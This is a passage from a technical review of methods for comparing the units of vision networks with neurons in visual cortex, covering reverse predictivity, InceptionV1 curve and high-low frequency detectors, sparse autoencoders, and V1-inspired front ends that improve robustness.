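Σ_ij T_ij C_ij

where C_ij is the correlation between unit i and neuron j, and T_ij is the share of the total weight given to that pair. Each of the N units must distribute a weight of 1/N among the neurons, and each of the M neurons must receive 1/M in total. With three units and three neurons this reduces to one-to-one pairing. In the example above, the best pairing matches each unit with the neuron of the same number, and the score is (1 + 0.58 + 0.33)/3 = 0.64. Regression gave the same layer a score of 1.

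Of the methods in this section, soft matching is the closest to a test of functional diversity. Every unit and every neuron must be matched, so the score drops if the network lacks a kind of cell found in the cortex, has a kind of unit that the cortex lacks, or has the right kinds in the wrong proportions. Unlike separate histograms of each property, the score also depends on which properties occur together in one cell.

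Correlation ignores scale and baseline, though. The invented "sharp" cell and its copy with a raised baseline have circular variances of 0.17 and 0.58 but a correlation of exactly 1, so soft matching would treat them as identical.

According to Thobani and colleagues, Khosla and Williams found that soft matching could distinguish networks that regression could not. They also found that the tuning of individual units recurs across trained networks more than it would if networks could mix their units freely. That suggests individual units are worth comparing, at least between networks.

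### Prediction from a few units

Regression with a limited number of units falls between full regression and one-to-one matching. In the example, predicting neuron 2 takes two units. Yerxa and colleagues varied the limit from 5 to 1,000 units per neuron. They chose the units with LASSO, a regression that penalizes the absolute size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero, and then refitted the chosen units with ridge regression.

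Their study mainly tested a way of training a network's three stages separately, without error signals from later stages. Each stage learned to give similar responses to successive frames of a simulated video and different responses to different videos. The objective derives from manifold capacity, a measure of how many groups of responses a simple linear readout can separate. The resulting network predicted responses in V1, V2 and V4 about as well as an AlexNet trained to resist adversarial changes, and better than one trained on labels.

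Trained networks differed more clearly from random ones when fewer units could be used to predict each neuron. In V1, the random network came close to the label-trained one only when it could use hundreds of units per neuron. In V2, most of the difference between models came from the first few units, and adding more helped all the models by about the same amount. The random networks apparently predict neurons by combining many poorly matched units, whereas the trained ones have some units that are individually informative.

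A five-unit fit still combines units, and LASSO picks them from tens of thousands of candidates, so some will fit well by chance. The same is true of random networks, so the gap between trained and random networks is more informative than either score alone. The V1 and V2 recordings also used a narrow set of stimuli, textures and spectrally matched noise made from 15 photographs. Cells that prefer corners or curves could therefore respond much like their neighbours.

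### The mapping needed between two animals

How strict a comparison between a network and a brain should be depends partly on how well two brains match each other. Thobani and colleagues define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses from one individual to another as accurately as possible. They propose using the same functions to map between a network and a brain, in both directions. A network does well if these mappings are as accurate as those between two members of the species.

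The first test of the candidate functions used a simulated population of AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Soft matching predicted one network from another least accurately. The simulation included every channel at the centre of the image, so missing recordings can't explain this result. Even networks with the same design and training have units that don't pair up well.

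Ridge regression did better, but only moderately well in the middle layers, because of the activation function, the nonlinear step that turns a unit's summed input into its output. Before that step, the units of two networks were close to weighted sums of one another. The relationship weakened after the step and recovered at the next layer's inputs. Thobani and colleagues therefore undid the activation function, fitted a linear mapping, and applied the function again. This predicted one network from another nearly as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million images did.

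A stricter method might still be better at telling layers apart. To test this, they computed a silhouette score for each network's response profile at each layer:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average dissimilarity to the same layer in other networks, and b is the average dissimilarity to different layers. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, s is 0.6. A stricter method that makes all layers look less alike might give a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, which lowers s to 0.25. Soft matching scored lower for this reason, because it rated even the same layer in different networks as dissimilar.

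In recordings from 31 mice, the methods ranked in much the same order, with soft matching last and the method that accounts for the activation function first. In human brain scans, ridge regression did best, possibly because voxels blur the effect of the activation function.

A network's soft-matching score against the cortex should be compared with the score between animals, since another animal might score poorly too. A poor score alone therefore isn't enough to show that the network's units are unlike cortical neurons. Thobani and colleagues expect the best mapping to lie between the two extremes, with weighted sums only within small groups of related units, but they have not yet estimated it. They don't conclude that single-unit tuning is irrelevant.

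Their case for mapping in both directions is stronger. They compared human brain scans with networks, including topographic networks, which are trained with both a visual objective and a constraint on how units are arranged in space. Predicting the brain from the networks hardly separated the candidates, but predicting the networks from the brain separated them clearly and favoured the topographic ones, in agreement with earlier evidence about the layout of visual cortex.

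### Reverse predictivity

Ordinary regression, which predicts neurons from units, does not penalise a network for surplus units. A network could contain thousands of units unlike anything in the cortex, and the fit would give them weights near zero. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, measured this surplus by running the regression backwards, from neurons to units. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

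The neurons were in macaque IT. According to York University's press release *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the images were 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object (bears, elephants, faces, apples, cars, dogs, chairs, planes, birds and zebras) against varied backgrounds, and another 300 showing the same objects as outlines, as drawings or in other styles. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an earlier conference abstract, reports 288 recording sites across two monkeys.

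For each network unit, the prediction is

û(x) = Σ_n v_n r_n(x) + c

where r_n(x) is the response of neuron n to image x, v_n is its weight and c is a constant. A follow-up by Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, spells out the score on new images:

explained variance = 100 × [corr(u, û) / √(ρ_u ρ_û)]²

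Here u is the unit's actual activity, and ρ_u and ρ_û are the reliabilities of the actual and predicted values across repeated halves of the data. A network unit gives the same output every time, so ρ_u is 1. If the correlation is 0.4 and ρ_û is 0.8, the explained variance is 100 × (0.4/√0.8)², or 20%. Reverse predictivity is the average explained variance over units. Forward predictivity is the same calculation with units and neurons exchanged, averaged over neurons.

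Networks that predicted neurons well, explaining around 50% of the variance in their responses, often contained units that the neurons could not predict. When Muzellec and Kar predicted each monkey's neurons from the other's, they found no such asymmetry. They concluded that the mismatch between networks and neurons is real and that networks represent images partly along dimensions that the brain does not use.

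In these studies, "common" units are those that IT predicts well, and "unique" units are those it predicts poorly. The conference abstract used the top and bottom 10% as cutoffs, while Kostousov and colleagues used 20%. Because the cutoffs are percentiles, every network has the same share of unique units. The labels are useful for comparing the best- and worst-predicted units within a network, but they can't show how much of the network has no counterpart in the brain.

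The common units also predicted behaviour better. According to the abstract, 80 people and the macaques told the ten objects apart in all 45 pairs. The best-predicted units matched which images the people and macaques found hard more closely than the worst-predicted units did. This held for AlexNet, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. When the researchers ranked one monkey's neurons by how well the other monkey's neurons predicted them, the best-predicted neurons were again more closely related to human behaviour.

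Dodaro (2026), in *CIAN Seminars*, reports from a talk by Muzellec that larger network size and single-task training raised forward predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity. Training on several tasks relevant to behaviour reduced this trade-off. If the units that neurons fail to predict really have no counterpart in the cortex, choosing networks by forward score alone favours those with more such units.

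A good score in both directions would still not show that individual units resemble individual neurons. In the stripe example, unit 2 is the sum of neurons 1 and 2, and unit 3 is the sum of all three neurons, so reverse predictivity is also 100%. Linear regression in either direction compares the information that can be read out linearly from two populations, but it gives little evidence of how that information is distributed among individual units or neurons.

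### Raising the reverse score during training

Kostousov and colleagues tested whether training can reduce the asymmetry. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100,000 ImageNet pictures to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, and compared one late layer with 168 IT sites. They also looked at how the layer's variance is divided among its principal components. If component i has a share proportional to i^(−α), a large α means that a few components account for most of the variance. They added a training penalty that pushed α towards a chosen value.

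At the strongest penalty, reverse predictivity rose from 12% without the penalty to 29% in the networks with the highest α. To combine the two directions, the study used an index that Muzellec and Kar had introduced:

2FR / (F + R)

where F is the forward and R the reverse score. This is the harmonic mean, which stays low unless both scores are high. It rose from about 20% to 31%. Kostousov and colleagues call the loss in forward predictivity modest, but the reported figures suggest a drop of ten points or more, since an index of 31% with a reverse score of 29% implies a forward score of about 33%, and the starting values imply one of at least 45%.

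The reverse score can rise without units becoming more like neurons. As α rose, the layer's effective dimensionality fell, so its units became more alike, and a few neurons can more easily predict similar units. In the extreme case, if all three units in the stripe example were copies of unit 1, neuron 1 would predict them perfectly and the reverse score would be 100%, although two of the three neurons would have no counterpart. That loss would show only in the forward score, which would be 41%, and the index, which would be 58%.

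The experiment may show the same problem. The index kept improving beyond α = 1, the value earlier work reported for visual cortex. If it measured only resemblance to cortex, one might expect it to peak near that value. Kostousov and colleagues take this to mean that matching the exponent isn't enough to maximise alignment, and they caution that their results come from one type of network, one layer and one set of recordings.

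### Extra variety or too few neurons

The unpredicted units could have kinds of selectivity that IT lacks, or the electrodes could have missed the neurons that would have predicted them. The forward regression uses every unit in a layer to predict each neuron, while the reverse regression uses only a few hundred recording sites to predict each of many thousands of units.

Suppose that a network layer is an exact copy of IT, that its responses vary along 1,000 independent and equally strong dimensions, and that each recorded neuron mixes these dimensions at random. The whole layer predicts every neuron perfectly, but 150 neurons can account for only 15% of the layer's variance, even though the layer and IT match exactly. Two monkeys with 150 recorded neurons each would predict 15% of the variance in each other's responses. We would therefore expect symmetric predictions between monkeys whether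 or not the layer differs from IT, because both samples are small.

Real responses vary more along some dimensions than others, so a small sample of neurons can predict more of them than it could if the variance were spread evenly. The table gives the largest share of a 1,000-dimensional layer's variance that 150 neurons could predict if the variance of the i-th dimension falls off as i^(−α).

| α | Upper limit on reverse predictivity |
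|---|---|
| 0 (all dimensions equal) | 15% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 96% |

A steeper fall-off raises the limit even when the match to the brain stays the same, which could explain at least part of the gain that Kostousov and colleagues obtained by raising α. But their scores of 12% to 29% are well below the limits for most values of α, so a shortage of neurons in this simple sense is unlikely to be the only cause of the low scores. Noise in the recordings would lower the scores further, as would the activation function, which kept even twin networks from predicting each other linearly.

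The link with behaviour is better evidence for a real mismatch. If electrodes sampled IT at random, units whose counterparts they missed should be about as relevant to recognising objects as the other units, but the poorly predicted units were less relevant. However, the pictures show only ten kinds of object. A unit that responds to something in the background might be hard to predict from IT and useless for telling a bear from a zebra, yet still have a counterpart in V4, or in IT neurons that other pictures would reveal.

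Comparisons among networks also favour a real mismatch between units and neurons, though less directly. *Characterizing universal object representations* reduced each of 162 models to 50 dimensions and rated each dimension by how widely it recurs in the other models. Models with more widely shared dimensions predicted macaque IT better (correlation 0.74). Features peculiar to one network are therefore plausible candidates for "unique" units. But this result concerns predicting neurons from units, and a model's general quality could raise both how widely its dimensions are shared and how well it predicts IT.

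Larger recordings could help distinguish the explanations. If the problem is sampling, reverse predictivity should keep rising as researchers add neurons, and the list of unique units should shrink. If networks really have extra kinds of selectivity, reverse predictivity should level off well below the ceiling. A control that needs no new recordings is to treat 150 random units from one network as if they were the recorded neurons, and use them to predict the units of a second network that differs only in its random initialization. Any asymmetry would show how much sampling alone contributes. Muzellec's *Software & Code* page lists model-to-model comparison among the four mappings that the published code supports, so other researchers could use that code to run this control.

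## Curve detectors, sparse autoencoders and the choice of unit

Regression lets a layer's units combine in any proportion, so its scores depend little on what any single unit detects. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how networks compute their answers, have often studied units one at a time instead. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced Circuits, a project that did this for InceptionV1, a network Google researchers designed in 2014 to classify ImageNet photographs. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, part of the same project, sorts the units of those layers into groups, including detectors for curves, circles, spirals and small heads, as well as units that resemble complex cells.

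### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in a layer called mixed3b. Each unit responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, at its own orientation.

One of the main tools Cammarata and colleagues used was feature visualisation, which adjusts a noise image step by step to raise a unit's response, much like the search for a V1 cell's preferred image. It runs on the network itself and not on a model of a neuron, so the effect of each pixel on the unit can be calculated exactly. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the unit's activity, so the method shows cause as well as correlation. They also optimised batches of images with a reward for differing from one another, which should expose a second preference if the unit has one, but all the images still showed curves.

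An image optimised to maximise a unit's activity doesn't show what produces moderate responses, so the researchers also examined photographs. The unit they studied most closely, number 379, was active in only 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's activity, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at a very different orientation, and unrelated images. Curves produced the strongest responses, but most responses were weak, and many of the images that produced weak responses had no obvious curve.

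How much the weak responses matter depends on how one counts them. Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activity by how much it contributes to the unit's average. For example, a unit with an activity of 10 for 10% of images, 200 for 1% and 0 for the rest has an average of 1 + 2 = 3, so the rare strong responses supply two thirds of it. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's output. The researchers attribute the rest largely to noisy images and to faint curves that the labelling missed. They found such curves in many of the "unrelated" images by tracing which parts had excited the unit. Their explanation is plausible, but the 55% figure is not corrected for these missed curves or noisy images.

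Cammarata and colleagues ran a cleaner test with synthetic stimuli. They drew curves at many orientations and curvatures and recorded each unit's response, as a physiologist would with gratings. The best drawings drove the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average activity on photographs. Units tolerated a wide range of radii, and changes of colour made little difference. Straight edges produced a partial response in a narrow band of orientations. A sharp angle partly activated a unit when one arm of the angle lined up with part of the preferred curve, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. A barely visible change in a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations. Tuning curves sampled in coarse steps would hide this sensitivity.

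When the researchers rotated an image, one unit's activity faded as the next unit's rose, and each tuning curve was roughly bell-shaped. The ten units are therefore close to rotated copies of one detector, and they add a range of preferred orientations to the layer but not much variety in sharpness or shape. Their tuning curves leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the full circle of orientations. "Double curve" units, which each respond to two quite different orientations, help to fill these gaps.

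### The universality claim

*Zoom In* proposed that features are the basic components of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The third claim is called universality. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a weighted combination of units, which is often a single unit.

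They presented all three claims as speculative and called their evidence for universality anecdotal. Curve detectors had appeared in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as in InceptionV1, and some low-level features also formed in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They argued that high correlations between units of different networks would not establish universality, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies could be highly correlated and still be different features. A convincing test would require characterising a feature properly in one network, showing that it forms in many others, and checking that the same weights build it.

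If universality is true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important networks separately. Olah and colleagues also speculated that brains might share the features, and thought that finding one first in a network and later in an animal would be "extremely strong evidence for the universality hypothesis." Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

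### High-low frequency detectors in the network and in the mouse

A high-low frequency detector responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen such units in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b. The researchers tested them with synthetic images that had a different frequency in each half, varying the orientation of the border and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit preferred a limited range of orientations, and together they covered all 360 degrees.

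The detectors' strongest input weights come from two clusters of units, one that responds to fine textures in general and one that responds to coarse textures. Every detector uses the same two clusters in a different spatial arrangement. In the next layer, the detectors mainly feed units that respond to object boundaries. The researchers found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

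The possible counterpart in cortex comes from a mouse study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* by Ding, Tran and colleagues, published in February 2026, though the study did not set out to look for the network's detectors. For each neuron, the researchers used a predictive model to synthesise 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while each was still predicted to drive the neuron to at least 85% of its response to its best image. When they recorded from the same neurons, the images produced 75% of that response on average.

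For many neurons, the 20 images shared a two-part structure. One part of the receptive field preferred a fixed pattern, while the other responded to many different crops of one texture. Images built with this structure drove the neurons 86% as strongly as the original 20. Images that filled the whole field with crops of a texture reached only 31%, so the neurons were not simply texture detectors. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part, and in about 5% the fixed part preferred finer detail.

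Ding and colleagues then filled the outlines of photographed birds and their backgrounds with gratings and used the model to predict which crops each neuron would prefer. Nearly all neurons preferred a crop with a border. For 39% of the neurons, the two sides of the border differed only in spatial frequency, for 22% only in orientation, and for 38% in both. Most simulated simple and complex cells instead preferred a single grating. In a statement from the University of Göttingen, Andreas Tolias, the study's last author, said that differences in texture and frequency are the kind of signal needed to separate an object from its background.

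The two-part structure parallels the network's detectors, but less closely than Ding and colleagues say. The network's units respond to fine texture in general on one side and coarse texture in general on the other, whereas the mouse neurons are selective for particular content. Replacing the fixed part with random pieces of photographs cut the response to 55%, and replacing the other part with another neuron's texture cut it to 74%. Across natural image patches, the frequency in each part correlated only weakly with the predicted response (median correlations of 0.09 and −0.14). The frequency results come from the model, not from recordings, though the recordings do support the two-part structure.

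The finding is a partial success for universality. The network result came first, and the mouse experiment could have revealed any kind of invariance, so wishful matching is less likely. But nobody had specified in advance how close a match had to be, and the study has no data from monkeys, whose V1 differs from that of mice.

Universality also concerns which features exist, not how common they are. High-low frequency detectors make up 15 of the 256 units in mixed3a, or 6%. If the two-part neurons in the upper layers of mouse V1 are their counterpart, the corresponding share there is a large majority. The criteria differ, so the two shares are not strictly comparable, but the same feature can evidently occur in two systems in very different proportions.

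### Units that mix features

Some units in InceptionV1 have no single clear preference. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic and suggest how they arise. One layer contains a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. Because cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network needs fewer units. This arrangement is called superposition. It works because a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles but for vastly more that are nearly so.

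When a layer represents features in superposition, testing its units one by one can understate the diversity of features it distinguishes. A feature spread over twenty units dominates none of them, so it won't show up in any unit's preferred image. A unit with two unrelated preferences has a tuning curve with two peaks, which can look like poor selectivity.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the hidden features. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, use a simple version:

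f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Wᵀf

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ f_i

Here x is the list of a layer's activities for one image, or for one position in it. Each row of W is the direction of one learned feature, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which gives the feature activities f. The second line rebuilds the layer's activity as a sum of the active features' directions. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on total feature activity, weighted by α. This is the sparse coding objective of Olshausen and Field, applied to a layer's activity instead of to pixels. The autoencoder computes the coefficients in a single quick calculation, whereas in sparse coding they settle gradually for each image.

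Mao and colleagues chose both α and the number of features, which is 16 times the number of dimensions in the layer. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) drops the penalty and instead keeps the 32 largest feature activities for each input, setting the others to zero. It does so partly because the penalised version can leave many features that almost never become active. Bozoukov cites a language-model autoencoder in which only 12 million of the 34 million features were alive. The size of the dictionary is therefore a poor guide to the number of features in the network.

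### Filling the gaps between curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1, using 5 billion samples of activity from ImageNet photographs. The autoencoder for mixed3b had eight times as many features as the layer has units. She then tested the learned features with the same kind of synthetic curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used.

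Some learned features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to orientations that no single unit clearly preferred. Information about those orientations was spread over several units, so a physiologist recording only from individual units would have reported that the layer barely covers them, and might have counted this as a difference from cortex.

The autoencoder also decomposed a double-curve unit's activity, mainly into a left-curve feature, a right-curve feature and a double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more with stronger penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature's maximum activity shrank and that of the two single-curve features grew.

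Suppose, as an invented example, that a left curve produces an activity of 3 in the double-curve unit and 1 in a neighbouring unit, and that a right curve produces 3 in the double-curve unit and 1 in a different neighbour. A dictionary with one feature for each unit and a dictionary with one feature pointing exactly along each curve's pattern both reconstruct the two patterns perfectly. The total feature activity per curve is 3 + 1 = 4 with the first dictionary and √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16 with the second, so the penalty favours the second, and more strongly as α increases.

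Gorton describes the work as an early report based on examples. She trained the mixed3b autoencoder on only one of the layer's parallel branches, the one with 5 × 5 filters, and later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches. This doesn't invalidate the features she found, but she probably missed others.

### One block for the whole family

The sparsity penalty that separates two unrelated curves would also split a continuous family of curves into many features, because a single feature pointing exactly at a given orientation always incurs a lower penalty than a mixture of its neighbours. A sparse autoencoder should therefore produce a long list of curve features whether the network has many separate detectors or one continuous representation of orientation.

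Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue for the continuous representation. The idea of treating the family as a whole is older. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) already describes curve orientation as a "tuning dimension" shared by a group of units. Fel and colleagues built a tool that looks for such groups automatically. Their block-sparse featurizer organises the learned directions into blocks and minimises

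½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

where D holds the directions and z the coordinates along them. The penalty is charged per block, so once a block is active, its coordinates can take any values at no extra cost. The size of a block's coordinates, taken together, measures how strongly the feature is present, and their pattern shows which version of it is present. Fel and colleagues compare a block to a complex cell, except that the block keeps the kind of detail that a complex cell discards.

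On InceptionV1, they gave each block 16 dimensions. A single block stayed active for curves of every orientation. To see how it represents orientation, they rotated a synthetic curve through 360° and split the block's output m(θ) into Fourier modes:

m(θ) = Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ)

The vectors a_ω and b_ω set the strength of each mode. The first mode completes one cycle as the curve rotates through 360°. The second repeats every 180°, so it is the same for a curve and the same curve upside down, and the third repeats every 120°. These three modes accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, 89% in all.

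Noise does not explain the higher modes. When Fel and colleagues fed the block an artificial input containing only the first mode plus random noise of matching size, the second and third modes came out at 0.04% each. A row of separate detectors could still explain them, because evenly spaced units with identical bell-shaped tuning curves also produce higher modes, with variance proportional to exp(−ω²σ²), where σ is the width of the curve in radians. The last column below shows the result for a width of 20°, chosen to fit the network.

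| Fourier mode | Network's own response to curves | Block's output | Row of identical bell-shaped detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6% | 58.9% | 43% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 18.3% | 30% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 12.0% | 16% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7% |

A bank of ordinary curve detectors with one adjustable parameter nearly reproduces the network's figures. "Ten tuned units" and "one loop with a few Fourier modes" are therefore largely two descriptions of the same activity, and the Fourier result isn't evidence for one over the other.

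Fel and colleagues make a separate argument based on how compactly each description encodes a layer's activity. Some of the bits specify which features are active. Picking 8 blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions and all 12,288 directions can switch on separately, picking 24 directions takes about 247 bits. Blocks need more bits for other parts of the description, but on DINOv3 the total was lowest for blocks of two to four dimensions. Even blocks with 16 dimensions available used only about three on average. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and that only the direction of the effect is reliable.

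This is decent evidence that single directions are the wrong building block for many visual features. It is weaker evidence about what the network itself uses. InceptionV1 applies ReLU to each unit separately, so the next layer receives separate non-negative activities. The circle detectors, for instance, take input from individual curve units at the appropriate places.

### How many curve detectors are there?

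The number of curve detectors in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer depends on what one counts. There are ten if one counts units and excludes the double-curve ones, more if one counts the features of a sparse autoencoder, and one if a large enough block can represent the whole family.

The number of autoencoder features is adjustable. In the simplest case, a curve's orientation is a point on a circle in the layer's activity, and only one feature is active at a time. The share of the variance that evenly spaced features don't explain then depends on how many features there are.

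| Features around the circle | Variance missed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |
| One two-dimensional block | 0% |

The choice between 8 and 16 features depends on how much error the researcher accepts and how many features the dictionary has available, not on the circle itself. If two features may be active together, three directions 120° apart are enough to reproduce every point exactly. The number of blocks isn't fixed either. Each Fourier mode needs two dimensions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so the three main modes need six. Blocks of three dimensions, which is near the best size for DINOv3, would split the curve family again.

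The choice of unit also affects measures of sharpness. A single unit has a bell-shaped tuning curve, learned features become narrower as their number grows, and a block that is active at every orientation would look almost untuned if one measured only its overall strength. The range of orientations covered depends less on this choice, since the learned features and the block cover the whole circle and the single units nearly do.

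The choice of unit also complicates comparisons with the brain. Mao and colleagues matched learned features from six vision networks to voxels in human brain scans and report similarities of up to 0.76, reached by the best voxel in one of eight people. The average over voxels was 0.24, even though each voxel was paired with its best match among the features from every layer of every network. Like other comparisons based on brain scans, this one can't match learned features to single cells.

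### Do counts of neuron types have the same problem?

Unlike a learned feature, a neuron is a physical object, so its tuning curve doesn't depend on how anyone groups the population. Sorting neurons into types, however, does involve a choice. The tidy clusters that Nellen and colleagues could force on mouse V1 cells depend on the settings, as do the pieces into which a sparse autoencoder divides a circle.

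In the mouse invariance study, Ding and colleagues similarly found that V1 neurons formed a continuous spectrum. They scored 10,228 neurons by how much each neuron's 20 images differed, on a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. Names such as "texture cell" and "bipartite cell" help describe examples but don't by themselves establish separate classes.

Placing neurons on a single scale can also hide differences in structure. A neuron in the middle could be a blend of simple and complex, tolerating moderate changes everywhere in its field, or it could tolerate large changes in one part and none in the other. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Ding and colleagues tested the blend by building images from two fully overlapping parts. These images were less varied and drove the neurons less well than images that divided the field into two parts.

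Types can still be real, since Nellen and colleagues' method did recover the known types of retinal ganglion cells. A similar test for learned features would be to train many autoencoders with different sizes, penalties and starting weights, and count only the features that recur. Gorton's left and right curves persisted under stronger penalties and her double curve faded, but three autoencoders are a small sample. For a family such as the curves, the test might well find no stable number of features, and the distribution of tuning along the continuum would then be more informative than a count.

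## Changing a network's selectivity and measuring the effect

A network's units can resemble neurons without this improving the network's performance. To find out whether a kind of selectivity matters, researchers change it and measure how performance changes. Some build cortex-like units into a network. Others remove selective units, or train networks to have fewer of them.

### A fixed V1 stage in front of a trained network

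In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first tested 30 image networks with adversarial attacks, which use a network's own weights to calculate a tiny change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. Networks that better predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons kept more of their accuracy under attack (r = 0.85, or 0.73 without the three networks trained on attacked images).

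They then replaced the first block of several networks with a fixed model of V1, the VOneBlock, and trained the remaining layers on ImageNet as usual. They call the combination a VOneNet. Its first stage has 512 Gabor filters of 25 × 25 pixels. The filters' parameters come from macaque recordings, as do those in the later Gabor model by Marques and colleagues.

Half the filters feed simple-cell units, which set negative responses to zero. The other half feed complex-cell units, which combine a filter's response s with the response s′ of the same filter shifted by a quarter of a cycle:

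complex response = √((s² + s′²)/2)

For a drifting grating, s follows a cosine and s′ a sine, so the sum of squares stays constant wherever the stripes fall.

The last stage adds random noise to each unit, with a variance equal to the unit's response, because the variance of a V1 neuron's spike count is about equal to its mean. Dapello and colleagues scaled the responses to an average of 0.324 spikes, the average for a V1 neuron over 25 milliseconds. At that average, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57 spikes, nearly twice the response.

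The VOneBlock explained 0.375 of the variance in the V1 recordings, more than any ordinary ImageNet-trained network in the comparison. A Gabor bank with the parameters that Cadena and colleagues had used explained 0.296, so the choice of parameters affects how well the bank predicts neurons. The corrupted ImageNet images used to test accuracy have 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression.

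| Network | Clean images | Under attack | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| ResNet-50 with VOneBlock | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-50 trained on attacked images | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| ResNet-50 trained with added noise and altered textures | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |

Nearly all of the gain is against attacks. The average gain on corrupted images is small because large gains and losses offset each other. Accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points on noisy images and by 16 on pixelated ones, but fell by 14 points on foggy images and by 10 on low-contrast ones.

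### Which parts of the V1 stage matter

Dapello and colleagues changed one part of the VOneBlock at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the full VOneNet.

| Change to the VOneBlock | Under attack | Corrupted images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor parameters drawn uniformly from the same ranges | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
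| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Complex cells replaced by simple cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Simple cells replaced by complex cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

A VOneNet trained without noise is 20.5% accurate under attack, only four points above the ordinary ResNet-50. Adding the VOneNet's noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the VOneNet's improvement. The VOneNet kept more than half of its gain when the noise was turned off after training, so much of the benefit comes from what the later layers learn when their input is noisy.

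The noise result also undermines the correlation that motivated the work. VOneNets with and without noise predict V1 neurons about equally well, but their accuracies under attack differ by 30 points. So predicting V1 better isn't enough to make a network robust, and Dapello and colleagues concede that the relationship is far from resolved.

The first row is the most relevant to functional diversity, and it shows that replacing the macaque distributions with uniform ones made almost no difference. But this compares two varied populations, since the uniform filters cover the same ranges as the macaque ones. A test of whether variety itself matters would give every channel the median shape and change only its orientation and position. The closest test in the study compared VOneBlocks with 64 to 1,024 channels. Accuracy on clean and corrupted images rose with the number of channels, but accuracy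 under attack was highest with 64 and 128. Adding channels increases both filter variety and capacity, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

### A second test of the parameter distributions

Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, repeated the comparison and reached a stronger conclusion. They put Gabor stages in front of a ResNet-18, left out the noise, and trained four copies of each version on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with smaller images. The version with uniform parameters was 8.72% less accurate on corrupted images than the one with macaque parameters, and it did worse on all 15 kinds of corruption.

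The two results are closer than they look, because the 8.72% drop that Barbulescu and colleagues found is relative. Dapello and colleagues found a drop of 1.1 points from 40.0, which is a relative drop of 2.8%. For the three kinds of noise, their relative drops were 7% to 9%, about the size of Barbulescu and colleagues' overall drop. The noise in the original VOneBlock may also have hidden part of the effect.

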